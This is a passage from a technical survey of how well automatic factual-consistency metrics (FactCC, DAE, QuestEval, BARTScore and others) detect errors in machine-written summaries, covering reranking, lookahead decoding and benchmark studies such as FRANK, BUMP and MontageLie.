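Among the summaries the procedure changed, the share that were faithful more than doubled. The procedure left most of BART's summaries unchanged, so the gain over all of them is about 4.7 percentage points. FEQA, the question-answering metric, rose by only three points on the changed summaries, so here it understated the improvement people saw.

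The bottom row shows that for every ten summaries that lost their invented content, roughly six became faithful and four gained a new error made from the article's own material. One summary correctly gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, but the article didn't contain that number, so the system replaced it with 39. The new age is false and harder to catch by searching the article, because 39 appears there.

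### Choosing with four metrics at once

Wan and colleagues went back to ordinary beam candidates and combined four metrics. Three of them are FactCC, DAE and QuestEval. The fourth, BS-Fact, measures how closely a language model's encodings of the summary's words match those of words in the source. A linear regression on human judgements supplied the weights:

score = 0.29 · FactCC − 0.29 · DAE + 1.97 · BS-Fact + 0.94 · QuestEval − 1.91

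DAE has a negative weight because Wan and colleagues used it as an error rate, counting a sentence as wrong if any of its arcs was unsupported. For each article, BART produced ten candidate summaries by beam search, and the reranker selected the one with the highest combined score.

Choosing the top-scoring summary improved factual consistency as measured by the metrics. On XSum, the FactCC score rose from 22.97 to 40.11, DAE's error rate fell from 63.49 to 51.48, and QuestEval rose from 37.05 to 40.10. On CNN/DM, FactCC rose from 84.23 to 90.27 and DAE's error rate fell from 3.30 to 1.92.

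These gains are partly circular, since the reranker chose summaries because they scored well on the same four metrics. The highest of ten scores will beat the average score even if the differences between them have nothing to do with accuracy. Wan and colleagues also ran the reranker with one metric at a time, and their XSum results make the problem visible:

| Selection by | FactCC (higher is better) | DAE error (lower is better) | QuestEval (higher is better) | BS-Fact (higher is better) |
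|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam order | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 | 89.45 |
| FactCC | 41.93 | 63.47 | 37.01 | 89.44 |
| DAE | 23.27 | 50.82 | 37.28 | 89.54 |
| QuestEval | 23.07 | 60.35 | 41.17 | 89.61 |
| BS-Fact | 22.10 | 56.33 | 37.98 | 90.15 |
| All four combined | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 | 89.79 |

Selecting by FactCC raised the FactCC score by 19 points but barely changed the other three scores. Either FactCC detects errors that the other metrics miss completely, or the selection mostly favoured summaries that FactCC overrates. The second explanation is more likely on XSum, where FactCC's correlation with human judgements in the FRANK data was only 0.07. The BS-Fact result is more encouraging, because selecting by BS-Fact cut the DAE error rate by seven points even though DAE was not used in the selection.

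When one metric is used to choose summaries, a higher score on a different metric is better evidence of improvement than a higher score on the first. But that evidence still isn't independent if both metrics miss the same errors. For instance, FactCC and DAE could both score a summary higher even though its sentences were in the wrong order.

### What people found in the same summaries

Wan and colleagues had three crowdworkers rate each summary for 200 articles from each dataset. A major error was one that a newspaper would have to correct, such as placing a fire in Seattle when the article puts it in Portland. A minor error was one that most readers wouldn't notice or would find less important, such as "godmothers" for "godparents". The last row of the table is for lookahead, a second method explained in the next part.

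| Method | XSum, no error | XSum, minor error | XSum, major error | CNN/DM, no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 45.0% | 12.0% | 43.0% | 92.5% |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 12.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Beam search, reranked | 49.5% | 14.0% | 36.5% | 98.5% |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 12.0% | 31.5% | 98.5% |

On XSum, reranking raised the share of summaries without errors by six percentage points, or 12 articles out of 200. The standard error of that difference would be about five points if the two sets of ratings came from different articles. Both methods summarised the same articles, so the standard error is probably smaller, but it can't be calculated exactly from the published percentages. Reranking most likely produced a modest improvement, though half of the selected summaries still contained an error.

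Major errors fell by eight points while minor errors rose by two. In some cases, reranking may have replaced a summary containing a major error with one containing a minor error. That would help readers, but it would also leave them with more errors they are unlikely to notice. The two-point rise represents only four summaries, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

On CNN/DM, raters judged 98% of beam search summaries error-free, so reranking had almost nothing to correct. The metric gains on that dataset correspond to a difference of one summary in 200.

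### Steering the summariser while it writes

Reranking can only choose from what beam search has already written. With lookahead, Wan and colleagues applied a metric during the writing itself. At each step, the system takes the five most probable next tokens, lets the summariser finish the summary from each one, and scores the finished versions against the source. A token's value is then

f(yₜ) = log P(y₁…yₜ | x) + w · h(finished summary, x)

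Here x is the source, P is the summariser's probability for the text so far, h is the BS-Fact score, and w is the weight given to that score. In an example from the paper, "World" is the most probable next word but leads to an unsupported summary. "British" is less probable but leads to a supported one, so the added term makes the system choose "British".

The metrics work poorly on fragments, so a summary has to be finished before it is scored. When Wan and colleagues scored only the unfinished text during greedy search on XSum, the error rate measured by DAE fell from 65.35 to 64.06. It fell to 60.46 when they scored finished summaries.

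The raters found no error in 56.5% of the lookahead summaries, seven percentage points more than with reranking. FactCC scored reranking higher, at 40.11, and lookahead at 23.38, barely above plain beam search. A developer who relied on FactCC would have rejected the method that people judged more accurate. The main reason for the disagreement is that FactCC had helped to choose the reranked summaries.

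Raters also found the lookahead summaries the most informative, while reranking did not improve informativeness on either dataset. But the raters agreed only weakly on informativeness. Lookahead took 33 hours to summarise the XSum test set, compared with about four for ordinary beam search, so Wan and colleagues trained a faster summariser on the outputs of their slower methods.

Both methods could improve consistency just by copying more of the source, so Wan and colleagues measured how abstractive the summaries were, using a metric called MINT. On the 200 XSum articles, lookahead raised the share of error-free summaries by 29.9% relative to beam search and lowered abstractiveness by 7.3%. They point out that the gain is about four times the loss, but the two percentages measure different things, so we can't tell from the ratio how much of the improvement came from copying. When they included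 MINT in h with a weight of 0.25, the summaries became more abstractive again but slightly less consistent.

### Adding agreement among the candidates

A summariser that makes a mistake in one sample may not repeat it in the others. Soetedjo and colleagues used this idea in ConSUM, a reranker that combines consistency with the source and agreement with other summaries from the same model. For each article, the model writes 16 candidates and a separate set of 64 comparison summaries. The agreement score of a candidate y is its average match with the comparison summaries r₁ to r₆₄:

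A(y) = (1/64) · Σⱼ u(y, rⱼ)

The function u is MENLI, an entailment-based metric that compares one summary with another. A second metric, either FENICE or FIZZ, gives the consistency score C(y). The final score is

S(y) = w · Z(A(y)) + (1 − w) · Z(C(y))

where Z puts both scores on the same scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Soetedjo and colleagues set w to 0.75, so agreement counts three times as much as consistency. Agreement can expose a chance mistake but not a habitual one. If most of the 64 comparison summaries contain the same unsupported claim, a candidate without it loses points.

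In the version that uses FENICE for consistency, FIZZ is not used to select summaries, so it can serve as an outside check. The table shows FIZZ scores on CNN/DM for three ways of generating candidates. The first two columns average three fine-tuned summarisers (BART, PEGASUS and T5), and the third is for Llama-3, a general language model.

| Selection by | Random sampling | Diverse beam search | Llama-3 |
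|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 39.36 | 68.44 | 24.98 |
| FENICE only | 55.83 | 68.89 | 31.12 |
| FENICE and agreement | 52.44 | 65.85 | 28.50 |
| Agreement only | 47.26 | 60.60 | 24.73 |

With random sampling, the combined reranker improved the FIZZ score by 13 points, while FENICE alone improved it by more than 16 and also beat the combination in the other two columns. The order is reversed on MENLI's entailment score, which compares the output with the human reference. With random sampling, that score rose from 4.46 to 5.96 for FENICE alone, 10.44 for the combination and 11.29 for agreement alone.

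Neither metric is independent of the rerankers it evaluates. FIZZ works on the same principle as FENICE, and MENLI supplies the agreement score. Each metric gives the best result to the reranker most like it, which is the same circularity as in the four-metric experiment, though less obvious.

Human ratings could settle the matter, but those that Soetedjo and colleagues collected are too few and too close together. Three annotators rated BART summaries of 50 CNN/DM articles for factuality, on a scale from 1 to 5:

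| Output | Factuality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE and agreement | 4.87 | 4.30 |
| No reranking | 4.79 | 4.19 |
| FIZZ and agreement | 4.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement only | 4.74 | 4.31 |
| Human reference | 4.57 | 3.32 |

The best reranker scored 0.08 higher than the unranked output, a difference of 12 rating points across 150 ratings, and the other two scored lower than the unranked output. The annotators' overall rankings favoured the combination with FENICE and agreement alone, but informativeness may explain this just as well as factuality does.

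The annotators rated only summaries from diverse beam search, where the combined reranker's average FIZZ score was below that of the unranked output. They saw none from random sampling, which produced the large metric gains. They also saw no summaries that FENICE or FIZZ had chosen alone, so we can't tell from their ratings whether agreement adds anything to a consistency metric, which is the main claim for ConSUM.

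### Radiology reports

In medicine, reranking has also had a somewhat different aim, which is to match the summary an expert would write. A radiology report lists detailed findings and ends with a short summary called the impression. *FactReranker* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) generated ten impressions for each chest X-ray report and measured how well their medical entities and relations matched those in the radiologist's impression, using an F1 value called the RadGraph score. The radiologist's impression isn't available when the system is in use, so a model predicts from the findings which facts that impression would contain, and the system picks the candidate that best matches the prediction.

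This raised the RadGraph score from 45.10 to 53.17. When Xie and colleagues instead chose the candidate with the greatest overlap with the findings themselves, the score was 38.2, lower than the 44.3 for the first beam candidate. Findings contain many details that an impression properly leaves out, and choosing by overlap favors candidates that include them.

The eight-point gain reflects how well the summaries reproduce what a radiologist would choose to report, and a factually consistent candidate can score badly on that measure. "Unremarkable chest x-ray" scored zero against the reference "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process" because the two share no extracted facts. The gain therefore can't be converted into a number of unsupported claims removed.

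### Language models as writers and selectors

Most of these experiments used summarisers that were dated by 2025. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested reranking with general but still small language models. The task was to summarise one political side's arguments from a set of opinion texts. Llama-3.1-8B wrote nine summaries for each input, and Qwen2.5-14B rated how completely and faithfully each one covered the arguments.

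For the automatic evaluation, Ri and colleagues measured faithfulness with AlignScore and coverage with a judge based on a different model, Mistral-7B. This avoids the most direct form of circularity. They report that reranking did better than generating a single summary in both human and automatic evaluation. Reranking also beat methods in which models debate each other or revise their own drafts.

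Ri and colleagues had first tested which metrics could make such a choice. Annotators marked the main arguments in 50 documents, and a language model rewrote these as short key points. The team then built 370 summaries that mixed genuine key points with false ones, which either reversed an argument or came from the opposing side. A summary's true faithfulness was the share of its points that were genuine. This let the team measure each metric's correlation with the true values and its win rate, the share of summary pairs from the same source in which it scored the more faithful summary higher.

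| Metric | Correlation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Mistral-7B) | 0.71 | 54% |
| AlignScore | 0.65 | 77% |
| UniEval | 0.63 | 77% |
| MiniCheck | 0.58 | 75% |
| SummaC | −0.02 | 32% |

Reranking depends on the win rate, and Mistral-7B, the judge with the highest correlation, had a win rate of 54%, barely better than chance. Ties may be part of the reason, since a judge that rates on a short scale will often give two summaries the same score. The reranking itself used a larger Qwen model. SummaC would have done worse than chance. It looks for support in single source sentences, which works poorly for these summaries because they often combine several arguments in one sentence.

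A judge can compare candidate summaries directly instead of rating each one separately. *MAMM-Refine* (2025) describes groups of language model agents that pick the most faithful summary of an interview or a meeting from two or three candidates. With two candidates, a group chose more accurately than a single agent, by 7.7% on the interview dataset MediaSum and 3.2% on MeetingBank. The group's advantage was largest with two candidates, so a system with many candidates might do better to compare them in pairs, though this would require more model calls.

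The false points in the test by Ri and colleagues were large errors. For example, one summary praised Ron DeSantis's proposal for an election police force as a protection for democracy, when the source texts attacked it as a threat. AlignScore scored 77% on such reversals, and would probably score lower on two summaries that differ only in a date or in the order of two events.

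## Why are wrong links between sentences missed?

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) shows that copying sentences from a source doesn't guarantee that a summary is consistent with it. In one example, a news article reports that most climbers who try to reach the summit of Mount Everest fail, but that they leave thousands of pounds of trash behind. A later sentence, beginning "That's why", says that a team from the Indian army plans to climb up and collect some of the trash. An extractive summariser copied the sentence about the failed climbers and the "That's why" sentence but left out the trash in between, so in its summary the army is going up to collect waste because most climbers don't reach the top.

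The averaged entailment score, σ, rates each summary sentence alone, so it can't penalise this summary. Both sentences are copied exactly from the article, so both should score close to 1, with or without the trash. Reversing the order of two copied sentences wouldn't lower their scores either.

Metrics that compare larger or smaller units might do better, and Pagnoni and colleagues built FRANK partly to find out.

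### How FRANK tests a metric

Pagnoni and colleagues collected summaries of 250 CNN/DM articles from five summarisers and of 250 XSum articles from four, which gave 2,250 summaries with 4,942 sentences. Three crowdworkers judged each sentence with the rest of the summary in view, so that they could notice errors that span sentences. They decided whether the sentence was factual and, if not, which types of error it contained. Each summary's human score is the average of its sentence judgements, between 0 and 1.

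The workers who labelled FRANK reached a kappa of 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual, and 91% of them agreed with the majority. The majority's verdict matched an expert's almost perfectly on 201 sentences, with a kappa of 0.86. Coreference errors were harder to spot: when two workers marked one and the third disagreed, the third had found no error at all 69.7% of the time. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that someone who has just read the article already knows who "he" is and doesn't notice that the summary doesn't identify him. FRANK's labels therefore probably undercount these errors, and so may any human evaluation in which the raters read the source first.

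Correlating metric scores with human scores across the whole dataset would be misleading because the nine groups of summaries differ so much. People found errors in 92% of the XSum summaries but only 43% of the CNN/DM ones. A metric that gave every one-sentence summary a low score and every longer one a high score would correlate fairly well with human scores without checking any facts. FEQA's results look much like this, because its scores rise with the human scores across the whole dataset but barely change with them within each group.

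Pagnoni and colleagues therefore used partial correlation, which removes the effect of the system and the dataset. If M is a summary's metric score, H its human score, and M̄ and H̄ the averages for its group, then

partial correlation = corr(M − M̄, H − H̄)

A metric now scores well only if it distinguishes better summaries from worse ones by the same system on the same dataset. This is closer to reranking, although a reranker compares summaries of a single article and FRANK compares summaries of different articles.

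The table reports Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which depends only on their order. It includes three metrics not described earlier. BERTScore compares encodings of the words in the summary and the source, as BS-Fact does. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the human reference. OpenIE matches triples of subject, relation and object extracted from the summary and the source.

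| Metric | All data, Pearson | All data, Spearman | CNN/DM, Pearson | XSum, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| OpenIE | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Even the highest Pearson correlation, FactCC's 0.36 on CNN/DM, accounts for only about 13% of the variation in human scores.

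### Leaving out one kind of error

Pagnoni and colleagues tested which errors a metric responds to by recalculating its partial correlation after removing one category of errors. A drop in the correlation means that category had been contributing to the metric's agreement with people, while a rise means the metric had been handling those errors badly.

The correlation for both question-answering metrics, QAGS and FEQA, rose when discourse errors were not counted. Pagnoni and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, in which most questions are about entities. FactCC's correlation hardly changed, although its training data includes swapped pronouns. Training on such swaps evidently doesn't teach a classifier to notice a "they" that refers to nobody. FactCC did better than every other metric on errors within a statement, so its weakness is specific to discourse.

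DAE's correlation depended on discourse errors more than any other metric's did. Pagnoni and colleagues take this as a sign that checking relations between words can help with discourse. There is reason to doubt this, because no dependency arc joins two sentences and the version of DAE in this test accepted only 128 tokens of article and summary combined. A typical CNN/DM article is much longer, so DAE had no access to most of the text that could confirm or refute a link.

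These results mostly concern pronouns and other references. Across all nine groups, 10% of the faulty summaries had a coreference error and only 3% had a wrong link, such as a false cause or a wrong order. The one-sentence XSum summaries contribute almost nothing to either figure. FRANK therefore offers little evidence about false causal links.

The ablation also doesn't show what share of discourse errors DAE detects. The change in correlation depends on how the metric responds to an error, how common the error is, and how far it lowers the human score. A metric that caught every false "because" would show only a small change if the dataset contained few of them. Another could show a clear change and still miss most of the errors in the category.

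Pairs of summaries that differ by exactly one error would provide a detection rate, which is the share of pairs in which a metric gives the summary with the error the lower score. A reranker has to make the same comparison. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had people insert a single mistake into CNN/DM reference summaries, which produced 889 pairs. The mistake is a coreference error in 99 of them, but the typology has no category for wrong links between sentences.

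Ma and colleagues also found that the metrics that most often ranked the pairs correctly tended to be poor at separating faithful from unfaithful summaries across the whole dataset, so a metric that works well for reranking can still work badly for filtering out unfaithful summaries.

### What improved summarisers still got wrong

The FRANK labels also show how the mix of errors changed as summarisers improved. BERTSum and BART were the newest systems in the table below, and the only two built on large pretrained language models. The last three columns give percentages of each system's faulty summaries, and one summary can have several types of error.

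| Summariser (CNN/DM) | Summaries with an error | Entity | Coreference | Discourse link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 74.8% | 46% | 15% | 5% |
| Bottom-Up | 62.6% | 56% | 17% | 9% |
| Pointer-generator | 26.5% | 46% | 39% | 0% |
| BERTSum | 27.2% | 37% | 23% | 3% |
| BART | 23.8% | 25% | 33% | 4% |

Multiplying the columns gives rough rates for all summaries. Entity errors fell from about 34% of the sequence-to-sequence model's summaries to 6% of BART's, while coreference errors fell only from about 11% to 8%. Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly reduced errors within a statement and that discourse errors remained a challenge.

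They also write that discourse errors make up a larger share for BERTSum and BART than for the other models, but this isn't true of the pointer-generator network. That summariser, introduced by See and colleagues, often copies whole sentences on CNN/DM, pronouns included, which probably explains the 39%. These shares may also be based on few summaries. BART's percentages would fit a total of 24 faulty summaries, in which case its 4% for link errors is a single summary.

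### When every sentence is a copy

Extractive summaries isolate the problem, because a copied sentence can't contain a wrong name or verb of its own. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,600 of them, which 16 systems had produced for 100 CNN/DM articles. Two annotators labelled each summary and then discussed their differences. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries:

- Incorrect coreference, where a word such as "that" refers to something different from what it refers to in the article: 3.9%
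- Incomplete coreference, where the reference is ambiguous or missing: 15.4%
- Incorrect discourse, where a connective or a sentence fragment creates a false link: 1.1%
- Incomplete discourse, where a sentence opens with "but", for example, and the summary lacks what it contrasts with: 10.7%
- Other misleading selections: 4.9%

The incorrect kinds make a summary inconsistent with its source. Zhang and colleagues treat the incomplete kinds as less serious because the source still entails the summary, but a reader may fill the gap wrongly. Summaries made of an article's first three sentences had the fewest problems, because those sentences already belong together. A system that joins sentence fragments produced the most false links. One of its summaries joins "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", although the climbers died trying to reach the summit.

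Zhang and colleagues then correlated five metrics with the labels. For incorrect discourse, FactCC had the highest Pearson correlation, 0.24, followed by BERTScore with 0.18. DAE had 0.02 and QuestEval −0.01. For incorrect coreference, none of the five exceeded 0.09. FRANK had ranked DAE first on discourse errors and found almost no effect for FactCC, so the two studies disagree about whether DAE or FactCC is better on these errors.

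Neither ranking is well supported. Only 18 of the 1,600 summaries had incorrect discourse, and the fragment-joining system produced more of these than any other system. FactCC may simply give that system's broken sentences low scores. Partial correlations would have removed that effect, but these figures are ordinary correlations across all 16 systems.

Zhang and colleagues also built a metric for these errors, called ExtEval. One part runs a coreference model, which groups words that refer to the same thing, on both the article and the summary. If a "that" belongs to one group in the article and another in the summary, ExtEval reports an error. A second part looks for connectives and checks whether the neighbouring sentence they depend on is present. This part reached a correlation of 0.61 with incomplete discourse but only 0.20 with incorrect discourse, because it doesn't check whether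 the link between the sentences is true.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well ExtEval detects incorrect coreference. Of the 60 errors that people had labelled, it caught 28 (47%), with only four false alarms. But the method relies on finding the same words in the summary and its source, so it doesn't carry over to abstractive summaries.

### Longer documents

Longer summaries have more links between sentences to get wrong. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, applied FRANK's error types to 408 summaries of arXiv papers and US government reports. Most summaries had five to 15 sentences. Three annotators labelled 4,190 sentences and agreed slightly less than FRANK's did (kappa 0.52). The summarisers, versions of BART and PEGASUS, made at least one error in 35% of the arXiv summaries and 81% of the government ones.

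Summarisers that were given sentences selected from all over the document made more link errors than those given its opening. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the input, since sentences from different places don't form a coherent text. The selection removes the connecting material, so the summariser has to infer how the remaining facts relate.

Among the metrics, BARTScore and OpenIE responded best to link errors, while FactCC, SummaC and the question-based metric QUAL responded weakly. BARTScore is the average log-probability that a summarisation model gives to the words of the summary:

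BARTScore = (1/m) · Σ log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, d)

Here d is the source, yₜ is the summary's token at position t, and m is the number of tokens. Each token's probability depends on all the earlier tokens in the summary, including those in previous sentences. When a sentence opens with "as a result", the model has already processed the supposed cause, so a false link can lower the score. BARTScore therefore avoids the blind spot in σ. This explanation is less convincing for OpenIE, which matches one triple at a time.

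BARTScore and OpenIE were both poor at detecting entity errors. Koh and colleagues suggest that BARTScore rates a summary as plausible when it mentions a closely related entity from the source, even if it is the wrong one. OpenIE matches entities by the similarity of their encodings, so it can treat two different names as a match. SummaC had the opposite profile and did well on entities and invented content. Averaging the normalised scores of BARTScore and SummaC gave a higher correlation with human judgements than the best single metric, 0.38 compared with 0.32 on arXiv and 0.59 compared with 0.51 on government reports. A reranker could combine them in the same way.

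However, reranking with BARTScore will add little new information if BARTScore uses a model similar to the summariser. Beam search already orders candidates by their probability under the summariser, and BARTScore's ranking will largely repeat that order.

### Scoring the structure itself

Another approach, used in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025), is to parse the text into a tree that shows how its parts relate. The tree is based on rhetorical structure theory, which divides a text into clause-like units and joins them with relations such as contrast or condition. In some relations, one side is central and the other supplementary. Among 3,138 labelled sentences from long summaries, those with errors tended to contain more units and be less central in the tree. The difference in centrality was especially clear for the 35 sentences with link errors.

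Their metric, StructScore, takes the sentence scores of an existing metric such as AlignScore and adjusts them. If sᵢ is the score of sentence i, xᵢ its centrality, x̄ the summary's average centrality and hᵢ the height of the sentence's own part of the tree, the adjusted score is

sᵢ* = sᵢ^[(1 + x̄ − xᵢ)(1 + α·hᵢ)]

with α set to 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a larger exponent lowers them. A sentence that scored 0.9, with a centrality 0.2 below average and a height of 1, drops to 0.78. StructScore also cuts the source into chunks along the branches of its tree, where AlignScore cuts after a fixed number of words.

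Zhong and Litman measured the results by AUC, the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen consistent summary above an inconsistent one. Guessing gives 50%. Over five sets of mostly long documents, both changes together raised AlignScore's average AUC from 65.8% to 67.9%, but lowered that of a sentence-level MiniCheck from 68.0% to 67.3%. The effect on MiniCheck varied widely across the sets, with its AUC rising from 78.7% to 86.3% on arXiv papers and falling from 57.7% to 38.5% on groups of news articles.

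StructScore doesn't use the relation labels, so it doesn't check whether a link is true. A sentence with a false "because" gets the same adjustment as one with a true "because" in the same position. The metric treats complexity as a warning sign, so as a reranker it would tend to favour candidates with simpler sentences, whether or not the complex ones were wrong.

References between statements can be checked more directly. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked language models to write biographies from retrieved passages about people who share a name. One model combined the birth year of a swimmer named Dick Hanley with the death date of an American football figure of the same name. FActScore verifies each atomic fact separately and reports the share that are supported. It gives this paragraph 100%, because each fact is true of some Dick Hanley. Chiang and Lee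 group the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and check the whole group against one person's page. When people rated biographies this way, two of the three models scored 8 to 16% lower than on FActScore. The same check could help with summaries of several documents, which can also mix up people with the same name.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of texts that present real events in a false order. It is based on 1,303 human-written summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new text that presented the shuffled order as what happened. In one story, Mike is violent, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If her outing comes first, it appears to have provoked the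 violence, although every event is real. In a manual check of 200 such texts, nearly all kept the events intact but changed the meaning.

The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order. The easiest level reverses 80 to 90% of the pairs and the hardest 5 to 15%. The table gives each metric's AUC at those two levels and its average over all four levels.

| Metric | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
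|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| SummaC-ZS | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 56.5% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| AlignScore | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

The metrics that split the summary perform close to chance, as expected from their design. AlignScore's small advantage probably has little to do with order, since it stays the same however many pairs are reversed. It may reflect differences in wording between the original summaries and the texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The judge's AUC falls as the shuffling gets lighter, so the judge apparently responds to order, though weakly, and stronger judges may do better.

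DoveScore is the metric that Zheng and colleagues designed for this problem. It separates events from descriptive facts and checks each one against the source. It then sorts the supported events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the summary. The score is

DoveScore = α · E · O + (1 − α) · D

where E and D are the shares of events and descriptive facts that the source supports, α is the proportion of facts that are events, and O is 1 minus the amount of shuffling. Suppose a summary of the vaccine text has scientists run the trials, then sequence the DNA, then identify possible vaccines. All three events are real, so FActScore would give 100%. But two of the three pairs are in the wrong order, so O is 1/3, and so is the DoveScore.

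A language model has to do the splitting, checking and sorting. When GPT-4o-mini does this, DoveScore's average is only one percentage point higher than when the same model is used as a plain judge, and at the hardest level it is slightly lower. DoveScore also checks only the order of events, so a false claim that one event caused the next doesn't lower the score if the order is right. The Everest summary would probably get a perfect score, because its two sentences appear in the same order as in the article.

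## Why are wrong relations, entities and numbers missed?

Metrics miss many errors inside a single sentence, even though these should be easier to detect than false links between sentences because the metric receives the whole claim at once. The hardest errors to detect are false claims whose words all occur in the source. These claims give someone the wrong role, omit a condition, or attach a figure to the wrong thing.

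### False claims made from the source's own words

An article in BUMP, Ma and colleagues' dataset of summary pairs, reports that the football club West Ham bought Aaron Cresswell from Ipswich. A summary that swaps buyer and seller, "Ipswich bought Cresswell from West Ham", uses the same six words as the correct "West Ham bought Cresswell from Ipswich", so a metric that counts shared words gives both the same score. Counting pairs of neighbouring words helps only a little, since three of the five pairs stay the same. A question-answering metric might generate the question "Who bought Cresswell from West Ham?" If the answering model simply picks the other club in the deal, it returns "Ipswich", which matches the summary, and the metric accepts the false claim.

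Leaving words out can turn a condition into a plain fact. In an article cited by Kryściński and colleagues, police say that the mother of a quadriplegic man who was left in the woods for days can't be extradited until she completes an unspecified "treatment". A summariser wrote: "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41, left in woods for days can not be extradited." The name and age are the mother's, and the summary omits that the bar on extradition is temporary. Nearly every phrase comes straight from the article, and a metric has nothing to penalise where the "until" is missing, as with the lost "if" in the police story.

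A summary can take a number from the article and attach it to the wrong quantity. Another BUMP article values a drug shipment at more than $105 million and also mentions a seizure of nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine. A person asked to falsify the summary wrote "$250 million", using the number from the weight as the price. A search of the article for "250" would still find a match. Summarisers also round numbers incorrectly. One article dates the video game Space Invaders to the late 1970s, and a summariser changed this to "in 1970".

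### Pairs that differ by one error

BUMP lets us measure how much the overlap matters. For 693 of its 889 pairs, Ma and colleagues told people which type of error to insert, and later corrected the label if the edit didn't match it. They also recorded whether the error used information from the article or added new information. The table gives detection rates on these pairs, where guessing would get about 50%. ROUGE-2 is the share of a summary's two-word sequences that occur in the article.

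| Error and its origin (number of pairs) | ROUGE-2 | FactCC | QAFactEval | DAE | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation, from the article (116) | 51.7% | 49.1% | 79.3% | 87.1% | 96.6% |
| Relation, new content (76) | 63.2% | 60.5% | 86.8% | 84.2% | 94.7% |
| Entity, from the article (128) | 65.6% | 61.7% | 91.4% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| Entity, new content (115) | 86.1% | 59.1% | 90.4% | 93.9% | 97.4% |
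| Circumstance, from the article (82) | 51.2% | 63.4% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Circumstance, new content (78) | 79.5% | 59.0% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% |

Word overlap is almost useless for detecting wrong relations and circumstances that come from the article, but works much better when the error introduces new words. The trained metrics depend less on new words, though some are still weaker on relations. QAFactEval detected 91.4% of the wrong entities taken from the article and 79.3% of the wrong relations, which fits its use of questions about names and noun phrases. SummaC, the sentence-level entailment metric, detected 75.8% and 61.2%.

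BARTScore's high rates probably overstate how well it would rerank summaries. Ma and colleagues found that BART, the summariser behind this version of BARTScore, assigns lower probabilities to the edited summaries than to the ones it generates. BARTScore is such a probability, so it may score an edited summary low because the wording is unusual, with little dependence on the article. A reranker chooses among summaries that the summariser generated, where false wording is often as natural as true wording.

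For the other 196 pairs, people could introduce any single error they liked. Several metrics found these edits harder to detect. DAE's detection rate fell from 87.9% to 75.5%, and FactCC's from 59.5% to 48.0%. The examples suggest that this is because some of the errors were subtle. An article about a burglary describes a lift shaft that several businesses use, and the reference calls the lift "communal". When one person replaced the shaft with a staircase, nine of the 12 metrics in the study detected the change. When another replaced "communal" with "private", only four did, because a metric has to infer that a lift used by several businesses isn't private. In a football story, all 12 metrics detected the change from "urged" to "discouraged", but only eight detected an edit that described a player who had signed a contract as "considering signing" it.

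### How far the score falls

A metric can respond to an error and still respond too weakly to change a ranking. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, set five conditions for a valid metric:

- Boundedness: a summary's score lies between the score of a random summary from the dataset and that of the human reference.
- Sensitivity: the score falls as the number of errors rises.
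- Robustness: this holds for different types of error.
- Generality: the metric meets the other conditions on different kinds of text.
- Human correlation: the score agrees with people's judgements.

To test these conditions, they took 500 source-summary pairs each from XSum, CNN/DM and SAMSum, a collection of written dialogues, and inserted up to three errors into each reference. The entity errors were names from the source in the wrong place, names from other sources, and wrong pronouns. The non-entity errors were negated verbs and adjectives replaced by their opposites. The ten metrics included FEQA, BERTScore and several versions of ROUGE, but no entailment model. FEQA's average scores were:

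| Dataset | Reference | Up to three entity errors | Up to three non-entity errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 27.87 | 15.81 | 26.06 |
| CNN/DM | 37.56 | 25.12 | 35.63 |
| SAMSum | 55.36 | 29.62 | 52.34 |

Gabriel and colleagues measured sensitivity by correlating the number of errors with the average score. Each correlation uses only three averages, and any steady decline produces a value near −1, however small the decline is. FEQA's correlation was −0.99 or −1.00 in all six cases, across both groups of errors. Yet after allowing for the number of errors actually inserted, an entity error lowered its score roughly five or six times as much as a negated verb or reversed adjective. A reranker that used FEQA could easily choose a summary with "did not buy" in place of "bought" because of some unrelated difference worth two points.

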